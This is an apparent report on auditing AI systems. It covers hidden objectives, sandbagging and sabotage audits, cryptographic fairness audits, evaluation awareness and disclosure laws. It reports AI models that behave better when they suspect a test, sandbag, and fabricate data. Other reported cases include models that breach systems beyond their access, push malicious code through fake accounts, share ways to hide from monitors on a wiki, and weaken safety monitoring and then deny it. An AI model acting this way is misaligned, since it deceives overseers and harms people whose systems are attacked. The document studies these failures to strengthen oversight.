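Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage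 points.

Running the agent repeatedly would not make up for these failures, partly because some models were much harder to catch than others. Using chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64, and one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Five runs would catch 89% of the models at least once if each had the same 35.5% chance of being caught by chat alone, but with chances this uneven they would catch fewer. Five runs would also produce up to 50 guesses, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to decide which to believe.

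### Why a good tool may not help an automated auditor

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tried them separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and trace it to three kinds of failure.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have made the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. That is why the helper mattered so much: it tried many different prompts without waiting for the agent to think of them.

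A tool could also distract the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering the model towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

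In other runs the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating.

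Internal evidence helped when it suggested a subject the agent would not have thought of. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, because the tool had shown features related to government and regulation. Two of the black-box tools with a helper model found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

### Audits that include innocent models

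Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates do not measure how often an audit would flag a model without one. Suppose that one model in 20 has a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 58% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 29 correctly and 95 wrongly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging without raising false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, which is close to what users accused Claude of in November 2026. One team at Britain's AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The innocent models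 had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditing team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models as sandbaggers. Coin tosses would average 2.5 correct. Black-box methods failed partly because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Detectors trained on internal activity did better, but the double negatives triggered false alarms.

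The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The auditors found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect.

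*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful test, this time of Anthropic's own pre-release audit. The company trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions that were not trained to do this. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. One of Anthropic's researchers had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

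The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined the notes. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations get the worst possible score of 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, much like an innocent model's. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

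These saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection, and some stated their intentions in their written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues warn that sabotage would be much harder to detect if it consisted only of poor work that could pass for honest mistakes, as in most of the November complaints. Auditors would then have to compare average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic had not seen its automated agents do effectively. The result is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a Claude model that openly wrecked its code, but weak evidence about whether it would notice one that was slightly careless on purpose.

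### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has both a suspect model and the model it came from can compare the two. A bank that hires a contractor to adapt a public Llama model has both, but a ChatGPT user does not.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model a bias that a company might have a commercial reason to plant, a preference for the soft drink Fanta. The model favoured Fanta when someone asked about drinks and otherwise behaved normally. An automated auditor that questioned the model without knowing the subject of the bias identified the preference in only 33% of sessions.

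Even on unrelated subjects, however, the altered model gave slightly different probabilities to possible next words than the original did. The researchers attached a small add-on to the original model and trained it to reproduce the suspect's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. In symbols, they adjusted the add-on α to minimise the average of

D(suspect's probabilities ‖ probabilities of the original with α)

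where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The add-on had about 4 million adjustable numbers, against 3 billion in the model, so it could not copy every difference and copied mainly the strongest one. The original model with its add-on then brought up Fanta far more readily than the suspect had, and every session with the automated auditor identified the bias.

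A bigger add-on did worse. It learned the preference too, but detection never rose above 47%, probably because it also copied the changes that had been hiding the bias. The small add-on may have succeeded partly because it works in much the same way as the method that planted the bias. Talaei and colleagues obtained similar results with another family of models and after further training, but all the models were small.

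Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a different comparison. Their idea is that a model which already has a behaviour, even one that rarely shows, should need less training to display it openly. The auditor trains the model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a random share p of the adjustable numbers to change, and then calculates:

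R = strength of the behaviour after training a share p ÷ strength after training all of them

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts found this behaviour but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unaltered model they were built on.

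This is some of the best evidence that such techniques can detect behaviours nobody planted. But the auditor must already have examples of the behaviour, so an auditor who had never thought of postal districts would not discover the hypothetical bank's rule. The method also doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses such behaviour or raises a false alarm.

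### What more access buys

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses don't reliably find rare failures. White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Access to the training data and documentation helps them decide what to look for.

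In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three tasks. In each task, the probe first saw only the model's outputs, then the probabilities or raw scores behind them, and then the model's internal activity, layer by layer.

For the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smaller probes. It makes sense that deeper access helped little, because the difference in treatment is a difference between outputs, which the auditor can already see.

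Access mattered much more in the second task, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Also giving it the raw score and all the internal layers raised this to roughly 0.7 on average.

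The third task was to detect lies told by four language models. Access to a single internal layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More examples could not fully replace that layer. A probe trained on 3,000 labelled conversations with no internal access scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 conversations with access to one layer scored 0.92. But when the researchers tested probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the scores of even those with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. For some kinds of lies, deeper access made the result worse.

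These findings conflict less with those of Casper and colleagues than they seem to. Goyal and colleagues gave each probe a precise question and labelled examples, whereas Casper and colleagues were also concerned with problems that nobody has thought to look for. Goyal's simulated auditors also had no access to the model's weights or training data. Casper and colleagues consider such access important, and at least one of the three successful teams in the 2025 audit had it.

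The bank example shows how both can be right. An investigator who suspects that the postal district affects decisions can test this by sending in pairs of applications, and seeing the weights would add little. Without that suspicion, an investigator may never send an application that triggers the rule, just as a tester sending random requests could easily have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. In that case, a single line in the bank's code or training instructions might reveal the rule straight away.

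Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a model's narrow secret loyalty to a politician when the auditors did not know who the politician was. A backdoor is a behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of black-box testing will find.

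The internal tools in AuditBench gave weak results, so more access does not guarantee success. Greater access also doesn't require giving auditors a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a system but can't copy its weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that the retraining services some companies already offer customers could be adapted for their test. A regulator could therefore ask for the access needed to answer a particular question. For a fairness audit of a known factor, that might be little more than a large allowance of queries.

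### How realistic planted objectives are

The experiments with planted objectives resemble deliberate concealment by a developer more than an accident. Taylor and colleagues say their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and that models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to catch. AuditBench's models were also trained not to confess, which would not normally happen by accident.

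But a company might hide something outside the model's weights. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 took effect while the model was running, and the marker in Claude Code was part of the harness, so these techniques would not have found either one in the stored model. The researchers also gave their auditors the actual model in question, which a company might not do.

In other ways the planted objectives may be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a tendency that developed throughout training could be more widely spread. AuditBench's agent also had instructions to look for a planted behaviour, while someone auditing a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Because some of the differences from a real audit make detection harder and others make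 it easier, AuditBench's 58% is useful for comparing tools but is not the chance that an audit would expose a hidden objective in Claude or ChatGPT.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that more closely resembled an accident. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. They let the training reward whatever cheating the model discovered, rather than planting a particular objective. Anthropic normally tries to prevent this, and the researchers considered their version a plausible example of what could happen if it didn't.

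The model learned to cheat during training. In simulations based on real security incidents, it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get the answers to a test. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks. Yet when a task had no obvious grader, or no way to score well by misbehaving, the trained model appeared well behaved. The researchers found it very hard to tell from normal evaluations that anything was wrong, even though they knew exactly how they had trained it.

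## When the system tested is not the system in use

An audit is evidence of what users experience only if the system treats auditors and users alike. A difference in treatment can arise unintentionally, as with Anthropic's cheating model, but companies can also create one on purpose. People who write about AI audits often cite the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015, which met emissions limits in laboratory tests but exceeded them on the road.

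### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel" and told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they met the federal limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. In the official laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, noticed discrepancies in European test data, according to JD Supra. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit when tested on rollers. The researchers also put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities,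 along highways and up hills. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on these trips and the Passat 5 to 20 times, according to the university's 2014 report.

The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, so the instruments and routes were probably not to blame. A single faulty part was also unlikely to be the cause. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess appeared both in older cars and in newer ones that removed nitrogen oxides by a different method.

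The road tests showed that the cars polluted too much but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. CARB and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions, which the university had no power to do. In September 2015, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, which weaken the pollution controls during normal driving.

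The device was software that, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American, recognised the official test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the full emissions controls came on only during the test, and that emissions on the road reached 40 times the standard.

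The West Virginia University researchers could drive a car wherever they liked without Volkswagen knowing. Auditors can rarely test an AI service without the company knowing, because its computers receive their questions along with details of the account that sent them.

### The two versions of Llama 4

Meta's case was simpler, because the company gave a leaderboard a different model from the one it released. On 5 April 2025 it published Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. The score, which ranked second behind a Google model, came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which people could not download. When LMArena added the downloadable version within the following week, it ranked 32nd.

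A Meta spokesperson described the ranked model as a chat-optimised version the company had experimented with. LMArena replied that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it was updating its rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

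Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently, whereas Volkswagen had kept its software secret. The difference also came to light within days because outsiders had the released weights and LMArena could run them. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own chatbot, LMArena would have had no second version to rank.

### How few answers a company has to change

A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can correct just the answers the auditor will see, without needing a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators search for fraudulent ads. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam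 ads it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

The paper calculates how much a company has to falsify in a simple fairness audit. The auditor sends n cases to a system that answers yes or no, and compares two groups:

gap = share of yes answers in one group − share of yes answers in the other

The company passes if the gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than a tolerance ε. Changing one answer moves one group's share by 1 divided by the size of that group, so each change does the most in the smaller group. If n_min is the size of the smaller group, the number of answers the company has to change, m, is at least:

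m = (gap − ε) × n_min

Suppose an auditor sends the hypothetical bank 4,000 loan applications, half of them from the unwanted postal district. The bank approves 50% of the district's applications and 70% of the others, a gap of 20 percentage points, and the tolerance is 10 points. The bank can pass by changing 200 of the district's refusals to approvals, since (0.20 − 0.10) × 2,000 = 200. This changes 5% of its answers to the auditor, and it treats real applicants as before. Smaller gaps take fewer changes to hide. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point.

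The auditor's defence is to include some cases whose real outcome it already knows, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. It might learn the outcomes by submitting the same applications as an ordinary customer. If the bank changes its answer to even one canary, the auditor has caught it. With k canaries, the chance of this is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the bank cannot tell a canary from the other queries. With 20 canaries and q at 0.8, an auditor would catch the bank's 200 changes 56% of the time. More canaries would help, but each one takes effort to obtain.

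### Hiding the audit among other questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the company from learning which cases the auditor will check. They assume that a regulator can force the company to take part, as long as the computation required is reasonable. They also assume that the company is dishonest, would rather alter answers than fix its system, and can override any individual answer. The auditor has only black-box access.

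The procedure begins with the auditor and the company agreeing on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs all of them through its system and stores the answers in a table. It then sends the auditor a hash of the table, so that it can't change the answers later without the auditor being able to tell.

The auditor then draws a random sample from the candidates and looks up only those answers, using private information retrieval. As a simplified example, suppose the company's table reads 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is an approval, and the auditor wants the third answer. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives 1, which is the third answer. The auditor encrypts its list in a way that lets the company do this arithmetic without learning which positions the auditor chose, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The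 auditor sees only the answers in its sample, which partly addresses companies' objections about trade secrets.

Finally, the auditor calculates the gap in its sample, as in an ordinary audit.

The company knows every candidate but not the sample, so it has to make the whole table look fair. It also needs a margin of safety, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the table does. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing this many answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates:

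m = (gap − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ n_min)) × N_min

If the bank must answer 20,000 candidate applications, half from the district, and wants a 95% chance of passing (δ = 0.05), the square root comes to 0.066. The bank would change (0.10 + 0.066) × 10,000, or about 1,660 answers, instead of 200. The same 20 canaries would catch it 75% of the time.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the formula gives a number of changes that is certainly enough, and fewer would work. By a standard estimate of sampling error, about 1,220 changes would give the bank a 95% chance of passing, and the canaries would then catch it 63% of the time. With 1,000 changes, the bank would have an even chance of passing. That is five times as many changes as in the ordinary audit but still 5% of the answers, and the canaries' chance of catching the bank depends on the percentage. A bigger candidate set therefore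 makes cheating more work but does not by itself make it easier to catch. The chance of catching it rises when the bank makes extra changes to be safe.

### Costs and simulated results

The cryptography takes little time or data. Looking up one answer in a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. With an 8-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude preparation. For the bank, the larger expense would be running 20,000 applications through its system instead of 4,000, which is trivial for a scoring formula but could be costly for an AI agent that spends several minutes on each case.

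Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on models they trained themselves, using three public datasets: credit card customers, the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute, and social media posts labelled for hate speech. In each simulation, a dishonest provider tried to hide half of its model's gap. Four of the seven settings show the range of results:

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden sample | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Detection with 50 canaries, hidden sample |
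|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida records, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Florida records, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but much of this increase came from how the simulation worked. By the published figures, the margin of safety was larger than the tolerance in all seven settings, so the formula called for a gap below zero. The researchers then assumed that the provider would remove the gap entirely. Removing the whole gap requires changing twice as large a share of the answers as removing half of it, and a provider willing to accept more risk would change fewer. The hate speech result was poor under either method because one group made up only 8% of the candidates and the original gap was tiny.

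Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also cannot stop a company from preparing a special set of answers for every candidate. Volkswagen's software similarly reacted to the test procedure, so it worked whichever car the EPA picked. Only the canaries connect the audit to the service customers get, and they would be less conclusive for a chatbot, whose answers vary anyway. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions it cannot read, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

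Their survey of earlier research also makes clear that a company can manipulate both the explanations and the outputs it shows to auditors.

### Models that suspect a test

A system can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A language model may detect signs that a task is artificial, such as an obviously invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

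Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

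In about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That figure came from Anthropic's tests, not AISI's, so the two percentages do not show a trend.

The 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or believe it and act no differently. The figure also covers only tests. To behave differently in tests and in use, a model would have to tell the two apart, as Volkswagen's software did. If Mythos 5.2 also considered the possibility of a test in 90% of its real conversations, the thought would hardly help it tell them apart, and any good behaviour the suspicion produced would reach most users too. There would be much more reason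 to worry if it had the thought in only 5% of them.

But the figure does reduce how much a clean result can prove. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test conversations without misbehaving. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for Du's experiment, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If its output mentioned a possible test in 960 of them, only the other 40 can show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one, and the limit for those is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Even some of those 40 may not count, because the model may have recognised a possible test without mentioning it.

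A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The company's own measurements suggest that Mythos 5.2 often falls short. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the model's system card. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema objects, the card gives little or no indication of whether these choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

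*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, had a tempting opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

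Auditors fear this pattern because the model behaved better when it knew that someone was measuring its behaviour. But the result comes from a single task tested over a couple of days, with an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Across the rest of peralice's traps, Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system and wasn't built as a trap, so its good record may be partly due to recognising traps.

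Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software that real people outside the test relied on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

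An auditor who sees bad behaviour in a test can't dismiss it just because the model thought the situation wasn't real. The model may wrongly believe the same thing in actual use, and the belief may be partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Adding peralice's line to some runs and not others could help separate the two explanations, though a model that already suspects a test may behave well with or without it. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tests before release are still necessary but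 can't be the main means of control, and that developers should put more weight on staged releases, live monitoring and incident handling.

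## Disclosure laws, incident reports and outside evaluators

The developer holds the records from live monitoring and incident handling. Other people learn what these records contain only if a law requires the developer to report it, the developer publishes it voluntarily, or outside evaluators get access.

### What five sets of rules require

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The EU's AI Act sets duties for every developer of a general-purpose model and adds more for developers of the most powerful models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary.

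| Rules | Published | Sent to officials | Outside check | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | No audit required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No audit required | January 2027 |
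| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | Critical safety incidents | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documents on request; serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models itself | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Auditors whom the companies hire, by 31 December 2026 | Signed September 2026 |

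In its safety framework, a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must follow its published framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

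California relies on its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and on protection for employees who report problems. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

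### A hidden safeguard and a switched model

The safeguard that secretly weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers in June 2026 shows what these duties cover. California requires each new frontier model to come with a report that lists its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. A lawyer could argue that a hidden limit is such a restriction, though the phrase more naturally describes terms of service. Article 53 of the EU AI Act fits the case better because it requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations".

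Anthropic probably satisfied both provisions by publishing a paragraph deep in a system card. Its critics wanted a notice whenever software weakens a particular answer, but neither provision requires one. The European duty fits the case better, but it is owed to companies building on the model, so it does not directly protect ordinary users of Claude.

The rules do even less about an undisclosed change of model. SB 53 was not yet in force when ChatGPT began routing users' emotional messages to "gpt-5-chat-safety" in September 2025. If it had been, and if that model counted as a substantially modified version of GPT-5, OpenAI would have had to publish a report describing the model, but users still would not have learned which of their messages it had answered. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but not which model is replying. A host that sells a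 compressed copy of Llama under the original's name did not develop the model, so the state laws do not apply to the host.

Ordinary consumer law probably offers more protection. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a customer who paid for one model and received another has a recognisable complaint, though someone still has to prove the switch. The GDPR right that CK used in Austria applies to automated decisions with serious effects, so it would rarely help someone who suspects a chatbot has changed.

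### The wiki incident and OpenAI's reports

OpenAI began publishing regular reports of its models' misbehaviour shortly after journalists exposed a case it had kept to itself. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes what the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that anyone can edit. Over about two months, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, using the pages to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators started deleting pages in June 2026, one agent posted instructions for finding a backup page.

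The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses viewed the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down, which is reasonable but unproven. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. It also said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

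Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about similar cases after its agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. One of the members said OpenAI refused to answer.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for AI systems failing to follow human values and safety goals. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". OpenAI also promised to publish reports quickly, whether or not it had explained or fixed the behaviour.

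*Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six cases, which all came from unreleased models or training runs. During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its progress so that it can continue later. In 27 of these summaries, one unreleased model wrote instructions to its future self to ignore constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself a note to invent missing historical information and admit this only if asked. A third model could not find official income figures for a California county, tried an access key accidentally exposed online, and then made the figures up. Another had data about a lake but no web page to cite, so it tried to upload the data and cite its own upload. In the remaining two cases, models passed messages through an internal software store or shared files through a public hosting service.

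Outsiders could hardly have found any of this by testing OpenAI's products. Fortune reported that the total had reached 19 by 16 October and that most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public usually learned of them months later. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News quoted OpenAI as saying it had no satisfying explanation, so the company was at least keeping its promise to publish before it understood the cause.

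The people affected do not always learn of an incident before the public does. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once and followed California's 15-day limit, it would have reported the breach by mid-July.

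### Whether the laws cover these incidents

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The text of California's SB 53 mostly supports this. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm. Nobody has reported any of these from the wiki or the Medicare portal.

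The remaining kind of incident is more open to dispute. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents on the wiki shared ways to hide from monitors. OpenAI was testing them on other tasks at the time, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has risen, and could easily decide that agents cheating on tests do not meet that standard.

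Even a mandatory report might not have informed the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the laws so that the next incident becomes public, which would require changing this exemption as well as widening the definition of an incident.

The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Nolan writes that the article sets a limit of 15 days for serious incidents and two for the most severe, but those limits come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance.

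Some lawyers also argue that the Act does not cover these cases. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Editing someone else's live website seems to count as real-world conditions, but no court has yet considered the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

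### Anthropic's October report

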